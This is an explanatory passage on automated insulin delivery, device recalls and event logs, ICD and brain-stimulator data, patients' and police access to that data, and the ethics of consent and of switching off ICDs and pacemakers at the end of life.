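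Later systems need less attention from patients. In a trial described in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the 670G's successor gave fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer, with a similar amount of low glucose. The Egyptian users of the 780G left automatic mode only about once a week, counting both chosen and forced exits. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that users of the 780G, Control-IQ, DBLG1 and Loop spent a median of over 80% of the time in automatic mode in everyday use.

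The 670G had a similar figure in its children's trial, where parents had to take part, so a high figure from a trial is weak evidence of how many people will keep using a system. The newer figures are more convincing because they come from large numbers of ordinary users, but they may leave out people who gave up and stopped sending data. In the Loop study, 77 participants (14%) stopped sending data within six months, and the researchers could confirm only that 15 of them had stopped using Loop.

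Small studies of young users are also encouraging. *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life* found that 28 young people on the 780G were in automatic mode more than 99% of the time soon after starting. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 4 of 80 children and adolescents (5%) went back to injections within six months. That is far below the 30% who gave up the 670G, though the two studies involved different patients and may have defined stopping differently.

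### Three recalls and what patients could have noticed

Three recalls from 2025 and 2026 involved a sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The injury counts below come from manufacturers' reports of harm associated with each problem. The faults may not have caused every injury, and comparing how dangerous they were would require the number of users.

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read below the true glucose level. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that users might respond by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. These sensors can supply readings to automated pumps. If the true value is 250 mg/dL and the sensor reads 70, an algorithm would cut insulin when the patient needs more. The readings still arrive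 on time and look plausible, so a fallback mode triggered by missing data would not start, and no high-glucose alarm would sound.

Patients could often have noticed the error, but only by doubting the sensor. The FDA advises using a blood glucose meter whenever sensor readings do not match symptoms or expectations. The danger comes mainly from falsely low readings that persist, so an alert adult has some time to feel thirsty or unwell and test. Automation bias makes people less likely to test. A young child may not be able to describe the symptoms, and a sleeping adult may not notice them.

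The second fault appeared when a lost connection was restored, one of the situations the federal rule covers. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), a version of the pump software used with Control-IQ+ could miscalculate the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

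Suppose glucose was 260 mg/dL before a 30-minute gap in readings and 200 after it. It is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, so a straight-line projection gives 140 in another half hour, and no correction is needed. If the software wrongly treated glucose as steady, it would predict 200 and might deliver a correction dose of insulin while glucose was already falling.

A patient had almost no chance of spotting this mistake as it happened. The sensor reading could be accurate, so a finger-prick test would match it. Only someone who studied the dose history and knew what the algorithm should have done could see the error. The patient could still notice the effect, because the sensor's alarm would sound as glucose went low. Tandem phoned affected customers the day after it began the recall and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, which left the pump delivering their programmed rates. The FDA's entry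 for the Mobi lists only 85 pumps, so calling everyone was practical.

The third recall also concerned the Mobi. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report of an FDA announcement in November, explains that some pumps wrongly detected a blockage, sounded an alarm and stopped insulin. Delivery stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed insulin. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

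Anyone who heard this alarm knew at once that the pump had stopped, so the fault was much easier to notice than a false sensor reading. But they may not have been able to respond in time. Some would have been asleep, and a child at school might have been away from the phone that controls the pump. After repeated false alarms, people also learn to restart the pump without checking the tubing, which is dangerous if one of the blockages is real.

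The Mobi's response to a suspected blockage is safe only if somebody reacts within a few hours. A pump could instead retry delivery automatically after a few minutes and keep the alarm on if the blockage remained. That would shorten the interruption after a false alarm, but pushing insulin against a real blockage can build up pressure in the tubing and release an unplanned dose when the blockage clears. Tandem would have to show that its pump could retry without causing such a dose.

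## Recording what the device did and deciding who may see it

A software fault made some Mobi pumps misjudge the glucose trend. Patients could not have noticed it, but someone studying the dose history could have. An event log is a time-stamped record of measurements, commands, mode changes, faults and human inputs. Investigators need one to work out why treatment went wrong, especially if the patient was asleep. The log also reveals a lot about the patient's body and habits, so other people may want to read it for other purposes.

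### What an insulin controller must store

The binding federal rule for insulin controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, also sets a minimum for their logs. Under paragraph (b)(4), the FDA requires the controller to store:

- the commands it issues, and the confirmations it receives from connected devices
- its own malfunctions and those that connected devices report, such as a blocked pump or a sensor that has shut down
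- alarms and alerts, with their acknowledgements
- connections gained and lost

The log must stay accessible for "an adequate period", which the rule does not define. Manufacturers must also show that the system correctly logs critical events that happen while communication is down.

These requirements exist partly because the sensor, algorithm and pump may come from three different companies. If a patient is harmed, each company needs to know whether its product failed, and the rule requires them to plan who will handle complaints and investigations. Confirmations matter because a command from the algorithm doesn't show that the pump received it.

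The list leaves out glucose readings, the algorithm's calculations and whatever the user typed. The FDA's advisory closed-loop guidance covers most of this. It suggests logging system variables and parameters, mode switches (including any switch to a fallback mode), the number of adjustments, the number of clinician interventions, all inputs to the user interface, and anything else investigators would need to find the cause of a failure or injury. They would also need to know when each intervention happened and what it changed, because a count alone would not help them much.

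### Reconstructing a low at night

The log below is invented. The patient's target is 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50, and their programmed basal rate is 0.8 units an hour. The controller stops basal insulin when it predicts a reading below 70 within 30 minutes. All doses, including those the user requests, go through the controller.

| Time | Entry | On the rule's minimum list? |
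|---|---|---|
| 23:30 | Sensor reads 210 mg/dL, steady; insulin on board is 0 | No |
| 23:30 | Controller commands a correction of 2.0 units; pump confirms | Yes |
| 23:50 | Sensor reads 208; dose screen shows 2.0 units on board and suggests no dose | No |
| 23:50 | User enters 1.0 unit | No |
| 23:50 | Controller commands 1.0 unit; pump confirms | Yes |
| 01:20 | Controller loses its connection to the pump | Yes |
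| 01:30 | Connection returns | Yes |
| 02:40 | Sensor reads 88, falling | No |
| 02:40 | Controller commands a basal rate of zero; pump confirms | Yes |
| 03:10 | Sensor reads 67; low-glucose alarm sounds | Alarm only |
| 03:25 | User acknowledges the alarm | Yes |
| 03:25 | Sensor reads 63; user enters a finger-prick result of 61 | No |

An investigator can test four explanations against this log.

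**Sensor error.** The sensor and the finger-prick test agreed at 03:25. Nobody did a finger-prick test at 23:30, but the fall in glucose suggests that the sensor was about right then too. Three units of insulin should lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, from 210 to 60, and the meter showed 61. If glucose had really started at 160, the same dose would have lowered it to about 10.

**Algorithm error.** The investigator can repeat the calculation from the logged inputs. The correction at 23:30 should be (210 − 110) ÷ 50 − 0 = 2.0 units, which is what the controller commanded. The controller also stopped basal insulin when it should have. Glucose had been falling by about 0.7 mg/dL a minute, so at 02:40 the prediction for 03:10 was about 67 mg/dL.

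The pump lost its connection for ten minutes. At the programmed rate, it would have delivered 0.13 units in that time, enough to lower glucose by about 7 mg/dL, which is far too little to explain the low.

The controller's correction alone would have brought glucose down to 110 mg/dL. The user's extra unit accounts for the further 50 mg/dL drop, so it is the likely cause.

The most important entry is the user's request at 23:50. Without it, the log would show only that the controller commanded a third unit and the pump delivered it. Nobody could tell whether the user had asked for that unit or the algorithm had failed to account for its own earlier dose. The rule's minimum list doesn't include this entry, so a manufacturer that stored only the minimum could comply with (b)(4) and still be unable to say whether its algorithm had caused the low.

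Even the full log doesn't capture insulin injected outside the system. If the user had injected the extra unit with a pen, the log would show an unexplained 50 mg/dL fall in glucose, which exercise could also have caused. The devices' clocks must also agree. If the phone's clock ran half an hour behind the pump's, the user's request would appear to come before the automatic correction, and the algorithm would wrongly appear to have failed to account for a dose already recorded.

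### What an ICD records and who reads it

An ICD stores the timing of the beats around each episode it treats, how it classified the rhythm, what treatment it gave and whether the rhythm stopped. It also keeps an electrogram, the electrical signal that its wires pick up in the heart. A cardiologist can use the electrogram to tell whether the ICD gave a shock in response to a dangerous rhythm, atrial fibrillation or noise from a broken wire.

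The patient knows that a shock happened but usually not why. *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic* (Ferrick et al., 2023), an international consensus statement, therefore recommends programming remotely monitored ICDs to alert the clinic to every shock and having the clinic check the cause each time. It also describes an alert as reasonable whenever the ICD uses pacing to stop a fast rhythm, which the patient may not have felt.

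A transmitter at home or a phone app sends the data to the manufacturer's server, and clinic staff log in to read it. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this should work in Japan. Nurses and clinical engineers analyse the alerts, and a physician makes the final judgement. Clerks check that patients' transmitters are still connected, because an unplugged transmitter sends no alerts.

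The US-based Heart Rhythm Society (HRS) considers it reasonable for clinics to respond to high-priority alerts within one business day. Watanabe and colleagues allow two days, not counting days when the clinic is closed. If an ICD delivers a shock on a Friday evening and the clinic is closed at weekends, staff might not look at the recording until Monday under the first standard or Tuesday under the second. Both say patients must know that monitoring is not an emergency service.

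A patient who goes to an emergency department may get an answer much sooner. Some hospitals have a transmitter that can read any implant from a given manufacturer, even if the patient isn't enrolled in remote monitoring. Ferrick et al. cite a study of 7,044 such transmissions in which the average wait for a reading and interpretation was 22 minutes, 78% less than when staff had to call in a company representative. Only 9.1% of the readings called for action. These transmitters cannot change an ICD's settings, so someone with a programmer still has to come if the settings are wrong.

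### Whether monitoring prevents inappropriate shocks

Remote monitoring alerts clinics to problems sooner. In TRUST, a trial of 1,339 ICD patients, Watanabe and colleagues report that the median delay in dealing with rhythm problems was 1 day with monitoring and 35.5 days with clinic visits alone. If the ICD has mistaken atrial fibrillation for a ventricular rhythm, or a wire has begun to fail, those extra weeks give the clinic time to act before the next shock.

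The evidence that monitoring prevents inappropriate shocks is mixed. In ECOST, a trial of 433 ICD patients, 5.0% of monitored patients had one over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of those with ordinary follow-up, or about one patient spared for every 19 monitored. But *Enhancing Heart Failure Management* (Veres, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) pooled four randomised trials with 1,345 patients and found no significant effect (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.81). Veres, Kiss and colleagues conclude that monitoring had no effect, but the interval is too wide to show that, since it is compatible with both a large reduction and a substantial increase.

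Monitoring probably helps most when there is a specific fault to find. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* looked back at 94 patients whose ICD wires had failed. Of the 35 whose device or monitoring system could warn of the fault, 3 (9%) had inappropriate shocks, compared with 16 of the other 59 (27%). The 3 patients had one shock each, while the 16 had an average of 11. The study was small, and because it was not randomised, the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference in repeat shocks makes sense if the warning led someone to deal with the wire.

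Veres and colleagues also found 17% lower mortality with remote management across seven trials in people with heart failure, but results vary between individual trials. *The clinical effect of arrhythmia monitoring after myocardial infarction*, the protocol for a later trial, contrasts IN-TIME, in which monitored patients were less likely to die, with REM-HF, a trial of 1,650 patients in which weekly transmissions made no difference. Most of the alerts that doctors acted on in IN-TIME concerned abnormal rhythms. But the data did not link the doctors' responses to patients' outcomes, so the investigators could not say which responses had helped, and a log of the device alone cannot show this either.

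More data also means more work for clinics. Watanabe and colleagues cite a database with about three million alerts from 11,624 patients, an average of 258 per patient. Clinics therefore sort alerts by urgency. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, a 2026 review, lists shocks and sudden changes in a wire's electrical resistance among the "red" alerts that need a rapid response. A gradual change in the current needed to pace the heart can usually wait.

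### What a brain stimulator's memory leaves out

An implant's memory is small, and sending data drains its battery. Medtronic's Percept implant can stream the raw brain signal during a clinic visit. At home it keeps a much coarser record, saving the average power in one chosen frequency band and the average current for each ten-minute period. It holds about 60 days of these averages and then overwrites the oldest. If the patient visits the clinic every six months, roughly two thirds of the record has been overwritten by each visit. The implant can also save a brief snapshot of the signal's frequencies when the patient presses an event button.

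The device can change the current in 250 milliseconds, so with a single threshold the current could in principle ramp up or down 2,400 times within one stored ten-minute average. The averages capture changes in current better under the slower two-threshold rule.

The record also lacks the raw signal, which clinicians would need to tell real beta activity from noise. If the average power and the current both rise at four in the afternoon, the patient may have become stiff as the medication wore off, or may have gone for a walk that produced false signals. The stored averages could look the same in either case. An event button helps if the patient remembers to press it. Otherwise, the clinician has to try to reproduce the problem during a visit.

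NeuroPace's RNS System stores short recordings of the actual brain signal, including those a patient requests by swiping a magnet. These recordings are more informative, but the device holds only a few minutes of them, and new recordings overwrite old ones the patient hasn't uploaded.

### Patients' access to their own data

People with an insulin system can see their glucose and doses on a phone, but ICD patients have usually had to ask for their data. The French trial *Comprehensive vs. standard remote monitoring of cardiac resynchronization devices* used a website that only the treating physician could open. Watanabe and colleagues likewise say that only authorised medical professionals can access the manufacturer's server. But they list the manufacturer's own product development among the permitted uses, so a company can use a patient's heart recordings to improve its next ICD while the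 patient has no login to see them.

Hugo Campos, an American with an ICD, has campaigned for years for direct access to his own data. In 2015, he and other patients won an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Patients may now break such a lock to read data from their own device. The exemption, which the government has since renewed, does not require manufacturers to help, and few patients have the skill to use it.

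For most Americans, the practical way to get their device data is through their clinic. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, entitles patients to a copy of the records their clinic uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. This covers an ICD report in the patient's file, but often not data that only the manufacturer holds. In 2017 the FDA told manufacturers that they may give patients their own device data on request, but it did not require them to.

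European law goes further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, from whichever organisation is responsible for it, which may be the hospital, the manufacturer or both. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also entitled users of connected products, including medical devices, to the data those products generate. It is less clear how this works for an implant that a hospital bought and a patient carries.

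Many alerts need no action, and an untrained person could mistake electrical noise for a dangerous rhythm. These are reasonable arguments for having a clinician review the data first, but they only justify offering the patient an explanation with the data. A patient who has had a shock on Friday evening has a strong interest in knowing before Tuesday whether a broken wire caused it.

### Pacemaker data in an arson case

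Police may also want the data. In September 2016, a fire at Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio, caused nearly $400,000 of damage. Compton, who had serious heart disease, told police that he was asleep when it started. He said he woke, packed some belongings, broke the bedroom window with a cane, threw the bags out, climbed out after them and took them to his car.

Police obtained a warrant for all the data in Compton's cardiac pacing device, including his heart rate and rhythms before, during and after the fire. The Dayton Daily News article *Judge* reports that a cardiologist who reviewed the data found it "highly improbable" that someone in Compton's condition could have done what he said he did in the time he described. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and insurance fraud.

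In 2017 his lawyers argued that the search violated his constitutional rights and that it was unfair to use the record of a person's bodily functions against him. The prosecution answered that police can already seize medical records and blood samples. Judge Charles Pater allowed the evidence. He said the heartbeat data was "just not that big of a deal" and that there were other facts about his own body he would rather keep private.

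In 2019 Compton's new lawyers argued that doctor-patient confidentiality protected the data. According to Journal-News' *Is using pacemaker data ‘stealing personal information’?*, they said that hospital technicians had collected it for a physician's use, and that reading an implant takes a medical procedure, unlike downloading data from a phone. The prosecution replied that police had a warrant and that the data was not a communication between Compton and his doctor. Pater again refused to exclude it.

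Compton appealed but died in 2020 before the court heard the argument, according to Journal-News' *Prosecutor*. No appeals court ruled on the data, and no jury weighed it. A jury would have had good reason to look closely at the cardiologist's opinion, because the device recorded a heart rate, and the conclusion about what Compton could have carried also depended on the cardiologist's view of his illness.

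Refusing remote monitoring would not have protected him, because the data was in the implant itself. Watanabe and colleagues say that patients may withdraw their consent to monitoring at any time, but doing so stops only the transmission. An ICD has to record heartbeats to do its job, so the patient cannot realistically opt out of the recording.

### How much to record, and the case of brain data

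As the invented log shows, one missing entry can hide the cause of an injury, so investigators want full records. Full records can also protect patients. If a manufacturer blames a user for an overdose, the log may prove that the user never requested the dose. Data from an implant could support a suspect's alibi as easily as undermine it.

The case for limiting device records is that people accept an implant for treatment and cannot foresee every later use of the data it stores. Patients who fear those uses may enter less information or refuse monitoring, which would make their treatment less safe. A larger store of data is also more attractive to attackers.

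These concerns are strongest for the brain. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, argues that people have so far been able to keep their thoughts private under any threat, and that this privacy is the basis of their other freedoms. He defines mental integrity as control over one's own mental states and brain data, so that nobody can read, spread or alter them without consent in order to influence the person. He includes data that doesn't correspond to any conscious thought, because it might still predict behaviour such as impulsiveness. He argues that the right to keep the most important part of this data private should be absolute.

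Today's aDBS records, such as beta power averaged over ten minutes, can't reveal thoughts such as a person's political opinions. But beta power often falls during sleep, so the record might suggest whether someone was asleep when a fire started, which was the point at issue in Compton's case. Future records may reveal more. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) lists an experimental treatment for one patient with severe depression, in which the control signal came from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. A log of that signal could amount to a record of the patient's mood.

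An absolute right seems too strict for records like the Percept's, because investigators could not examine the brain signal after a stimulator had injured someone who could no longer give consent. A better approach is to match the detail and storage time of each record to its purpose. A stimulator could keep the raw signal for a few minutes and save it only when it detects a fault or the patient presses a button, while storing its own commands and mode changes for much longer. Investigators would then usually have what they need, and there would be far less brain data for anyone else to request. But if the stimulator failed to detect a fault, the raw signal could be lost.

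Lavazza also wants neural implants to detect, report and block unauthorised access to brain data. This too requires a log, but the log would record only who read the data and when, so it would reveal little about the patient's brain. Patients could use it to check that only people they had agreed to were reading their data, but few existing rules give them such a log.

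## Renewing consent, refusing treatment and switching the device off

A patient who withdraws consent to remote monitoring still has a working ICD and may still get shocks. A clinician has to reprogram the ICD to stop the shocks permanently. Many patients don't know they can ask for this, and others ask only in their last days, when a shock can no longer extend their lives by much.

### What switching off an ICD does

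Most ICDs are also ordinary pacemakers, as Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020) points out. Near the end of life, "deactivation" usually means turning off the treatments for fast rhythms and leaving the ordinary pacing on. NHS BNSSG ICB's *Deactivation of an implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, a local English procedure, uses the word this way.

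Deactivating an ICD does not require surgery or stop the heart, and a clinician can reverse it later. If a dangerous rhythm starts while the ICD is off, the device will not treat it, and the patient may die.

There is seldom a reason to turn off the ordinary pacing as well. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* explains that patients usually can't feel the pacing and that it rarely prolongs dying, because a failing heart eventually stops responding to it.

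A heart-rhythm specialist or technician normally reprograms the device. In the US, a manufacturer's representative can also do it at the patient's home if the doctor orders it. A magnet suspends shocks only while it stays in place.

Any patient able to make the decision may ask for their ICD to be deactivated. If a patient has lost that ability, the decision can be based on an advance directive or made by a legally appointed representative. If there is neither, clinicians in England and Wales consult the family and decide in the patient's best interests. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not attempt resuscitation, but the ICD's settings stay the same, so deactivation requires a separate decision.

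### How often patients die with the shocks still on

Swedish hospitals must remove every ICD after death, so researchers can read what the device did in the patient's last hours. Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* summarises a 2014 study by Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues, who collected 130 of these ICDs, 125 of them working. Clinicians had turned off the shocks in only 25.

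In the last 24 hours of their lives, 38 patients had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. Twenty-four had an "electrical storm", which the researchers defined as three or more shocks in that time, and ten of these 24 had a do-not-resuscitate order. Across the whole study, about half the patients had such an order (Gerstenfeld gives 52% in one place and 52 patients in another). Half of the patients with an order still had the device's shock function switched on an hour before death.

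The researchers got these figures by reading the devices, so the figures do not depend on anyone having noticed or recorded a shock. But 82% of the patients had received their ICD after a dangerous rhythm, which made another more likely. The figures may therefore be too high for people with preventive ICDs.

*Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a later Dutch study in which 9% of patients had shocks in their last month. Clinicians had turned off shocks for 42% of patients, about twice the Swedish share, which may partly explain the difference in how many patients had shocks. Only 35% had discussed deactivation. If both percentages cover the same patients, clinicians turned off shocks for at least 7% of them without a recorded discussion, perhaps because those patients were too ill to take part.

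The largest recent study, from Leiden, is *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed 1,606 patients who died between 2006 and 2022, of whom 671 (42%) had their ICD shocks turned off at death. That share rose from 7% in the first year to 59% in the last, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015.

Even this figure flatters the care they received, because 221 of the 671 deactivations took place on the last day of life. Another 935 patients died with the shocks on. So

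(935 + 221) ÷ 1,606 = 72%

of patients began their last day with an ICD that could still shock them. Some of them died suddenly, and nobody could have planned for that. The hospital does not routinely read ICDs after death, so al Jaff and colleagues can't say how many patients had shocks.

Clinicians had turned off the shocks more often in patients who died of cancer (147 of 248, or 59%) than in those who died of heart failure (229 of 506, or 45%). Heart failure often worsens and then improves again, so it is harder to tell which decline will be the last. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) found that only 12 of 51 such patients (24%) had their ICD deactivated.

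Waiting too long to turn off an ICD can be terrible for everyone present. A nurse interviewed for *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’* described an ICD that kept shocking a patient who was "actually dead, or was on the verge of being dead". The patient died within moments of staff turning it off.

### When to raise the subject

Doctors often implant an ICD without first discussing deactivation. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Good Death or Assisted Suicide?* describes a review of 91 ICD patients' records, only one of which showed any discussion of the end of life. In a European survey that al Jaff and colleagues cite, 25% of patients knew at implantation that deactivation was possible.

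Some patients don't want to talk about turning off their device's shocks. *Octo- and nonagenarians’ outlook on life and death* reports that 87% of ICD patients in their eighties and nineties had never talked with their doctor about what this would involve, and that 40% did not want to discuss it under any circumstances. A doctor can respect that wish by telling every patient that deactivation is possible and letting them decide whether to hear more.

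Replacing a worn-out battery requires another operation, so it is a natural time to renew consent. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review, treats each replacement as a new decision that depends on the patient's present health and wishes. In Leiden, 173 of the 1,606 patients (11%) had a replacement in their last year of life. Some of these operations were probably avoidable, though doctors could not have foreseen all of the deaths.

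*Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, a December 2025 consensus statement from the European Heart Rhythm Association and its partner societies, is the newest international guidance. It likewise suggests mentioning at the first implantation, where appropriate, that the patient need not replace the ICD later. It reports that about 4% of replacements cause major complications. When doctors involve patients in the decision, up to 15% would consider going without a new ICD, even when they are not near death.

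### The consensus on withdrawal, and the dispute over pacing

Professional societies broadly agree that doctors may turn off an ICD's shocks at the patient's request. The US Heart Rhythm Society took this position in 2010, including for patients who are not terminally ill. The British Heart Rhythm Society's 2024 guideline, *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies*, adds that an active ICD may delay a natural death that the patient would have preferred. *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*, a 2026 review, restates that deactivation is ethically and legally different from euthanasia and assisted suicide.

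There is less agreement about pacemakers. Some patients depend on pacing because their heart has no adequate rhythm of its own, and they may die soon after a doctor turns the pacemaker off. The American consensus permits turning pacemakers off too, but European societies have said much less about it. For *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (2024), Portig, Hofacker and colleagues surveyed 247 German hospital cardiologists. In general, 84% thought it possible and right to grant a patient's wish to stop pacing. Their answers changed when the researchers described three patients, all fully dependent on pacing, well informed and supported by their families.

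| Patient | Cardiologists who would turn off the pacemaker |
|---|---|
| Aged 85, expected to die within hours or days | 61% |
| Aged 60, with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| Aged 75, otherwise fairly healthy, whose living will refuses life-sustaining devices from that age | 14% |

Those who refused mostly feared causing distressing symptoms, feeling responsible for an immediate death, or breaking the law. Fewer than half the hospitals responded, so the exact percentages may not represent German cardiologists as a whole.

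*The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* defends the distinction by noting that deactivating an ICD does not cause death at once. That is true, but speed alone can't settle the question, because a patient may also die within minutes of coming off a ventilator, and most doctors accept that patients may refuse ventilation. Opponents need a further reason, such as that an implant has become part of the patient's body. Only one of the German cardiologists gave that reason.

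A better practical argument for caution is that stopping pacing, which is painless, may bring on breathlessness and other symptoms of heart failure, whereas turning off an ICD spares a dying patient painful shocks. A few of the surveyed cardiologists had seen patients suffer this way. This risk is a reason for doctors to explain the likely effects and have palliative care ready, but it doesn't give them the right to overrule a patient who still wants the pacing stopped.

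Relias Media's *Experts* describes what can happen when staff have no agreed policy. A dying man had been unconscious for days when his family asked whether his pacemaker could be prolonging his death. The clinicians refused to turn it off because they saw this as euthanasia. Nurses took the case to the ethics committee, which found broad consensus that deactivation was not euthanasia and concluded that the family had been entitled to ask.

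### Refusing shocks that were medically correct

A harder case for standing consent is a patient who is not about to die and whose ICD has worked as intended. I.M. Matters' *A patient finds that his treatment is worse than the disease* (2008) describes a 78-year-old man with severe heart failure who received an ICD with informed consent after repeated dangerous heart rhythms. Within days it had correctly shocked him several times. He said the shocks had made him a "nervous wreck" and asked for the ICD to be turned off, knowing that he might die without it.

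His cardiologist objected, arguing that a change of medication should stop the shocks and that deactivation amounted to euthanasia, and asked for a psychiatric assessment. The patient's son supported his father.

Paul Mueller, the physician who wrote the commentary, answers that the cardiologist would never have implanted the ICD against the man's will, and that stopping a treatment is ethically and legally equivalent to not starting it. He cites a 1997 US Supreme Court ruling that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the underlying disease. Mueller thinks that patients who are anxious about shocks need care, but that their anxiety does not show they are unable to decide.

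The team found the man competent, and an ethics consultation supported him. The cardiologist turned off the ICD, and the man agreed to stay open to discussing it again.

His earlier consent was valid, but it did not commit him to keep accepting shocks. It justified the ones he received before he changed his mind, but gave nobody the right to continue them afterwards. He had also learned what several shocks in a few days were like for him, which no explanation before the operation could have told him.

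The cardiologist's best point was that the problem might be temporary. A doctor who believes this should say so and offer to leave the shocks on for an agreed period while the patient tries the new medication. If the patient declines and has the shocks turned off, he can still change his mind later, though he could die before he does.

Clinicians can take much longer to accept a refusal. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe a competent man who wanted his ICD removed, although he was told that it had saved his life at least twice and that he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal event within two years without it. They and their colleagues argued with him for more than eight months without changing his mind. Removal requires surgery, so a surgeon has more reason to hesitate than a technician who turns the device off with a programmer. But clinicians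 can turn off the shocks while they discuss the operation. Otherwise a patient who has withdrawn consent keeps receiving the treatment until the argument ends.

### When stimulation changes what the patient wants

Doctors could ask the 78-year-old what he wanted without the ICD affecting his answer, but a brain stimulator can affect a patient's answer. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two such effects. With a threshold effect, stimulation determines whether the patient can make a decision at all. With a supra-threshold effect, the patient can decide with the stimulator on or off but chooses differently in each state.

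Margaret, an imaginary patient, illustrates the threshold effect. Her seizures stop her from weighing information unless her stimulator is on. Ruth, also imaginary, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With stimulation on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She fully understands both options each time.

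Because stimulation is reversible, Meier and D'Sa propose that if a patient seems unable to decide with it on, doctors should try with it off, or vice versa. The law in England and Wales already requires all practicable steps to help a person decide. If the patient can decide, doctors should offer to ask again in the other state, after waiting up to a few hours for the effects to change. If the answers agree, nothing more is necessary. If they differ, Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed.

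| What doctors could do | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the patient's usual state | It fits how the patient lives most of the time | The usual settings may later change |
| Follow the latest choice | The patient has had the most time to think | The state at that moment may be accidental |
| Follow the earliest choice | The patient will often have been in their usual state | The patient has had the least time to think, and the law would have to change |
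| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state, then ask again | It gives the fullest picture | It takes a lot of time, and the patient is always in one state or the other |
| Change the treatment options until the patient makes the same choice in both states | It removes the disagreement | A suitable option may not exist |

Meier and D'Sa don't choose among these, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic. They reject the view that the real patient is the one with stimulation off. Someone who has lived with a stimulator for ten years may regard its effects as part of who they are.

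Their proposal is therefore better at revealing a disagreement than at resolving it. It is still useful, because without it Ruth would have an irreversible operation without knowing how much her choice depended on the stimulator's setting. But turning off stimulation can bring back severe symptoms, and pain or fear may distort the second answer as much as the current distorted the first. Meier and D'Sa say that competent patients must be free to refuse the test. They also consider the test less suitable for patients whose stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching the device off could cause extreme distress or danger.

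### A patient who chose mania over immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, reports the case of the patient whom Pugh and colleagues compared to Ulysses. Three years after starting stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the 62-year-old man became manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. Changing the settings restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and no setting in between allowed him both to move and to think soundly.

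His doctors judged him competent when the stimulation was off, and in that state they asked him to choose between a nursing home and a psychiatric ward. He chose the ward, where the stimulation could stay on, and they had him legally committed there, as he wished.

The case for following this decision is strong. He had experienced both conditions, so he understood his choice better than almost any patient who signs a consent form. He also was not overriding a later competent decision, because he expected to be incompetent whenever the stimulation was on. If his doctors had refused, they would have been choosing the nursing home for him.

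The case against is that the man in the ward has to live with the decision and may object to it. His competent self also made it while unable to leave his bed, under great pressure to accept anything that would let him move. He may also be unable to take the decision back, because doctors can discount his objections as symptoms of mania while stimulation is on, and only they can turn it off so that he could object competently. In a later article on the ethics of brain stimulation, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note that patients can stop taking a drug themselves but depend largely on a doctor for a stimulator's settings.

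A decision like this should therefore expire unless the patient renews it. His doctors could agree with him beforehand to turn down the stimulation every few months, wait until he was competent, tell him what had happened in the meantime and ask again. He could also set conditions for stopping early, such as violence or persistent distress. He would have some bad days as a result, but also a regular chance to change his mind.

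Such an arrangement should bind patients only when they cannot decide for themselves. Meier and D'Sa point out that under present law, an earlier competent decision cannot bind a patient who is still competent. The 78-year-old could not have signed away his right to refuse shocks, even if he had expected that fear would later make him refuse them.

### Changes the patient did not choose

Sometimes the device changes while the patient's wishes stay the same. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future changes. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the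 FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a glucose-prediction algorithm on new data and release the retrained version only if it passed the agreed tests.

This is much like standing consent, except that it comes from the FDA rather than the patient. The FDA recommends telling users that their device may change under such a plan, but telling them doesn't show that they agree to a particular change. The FDA's approval also doesn't settle whether the new treatment is still the one they accepted.

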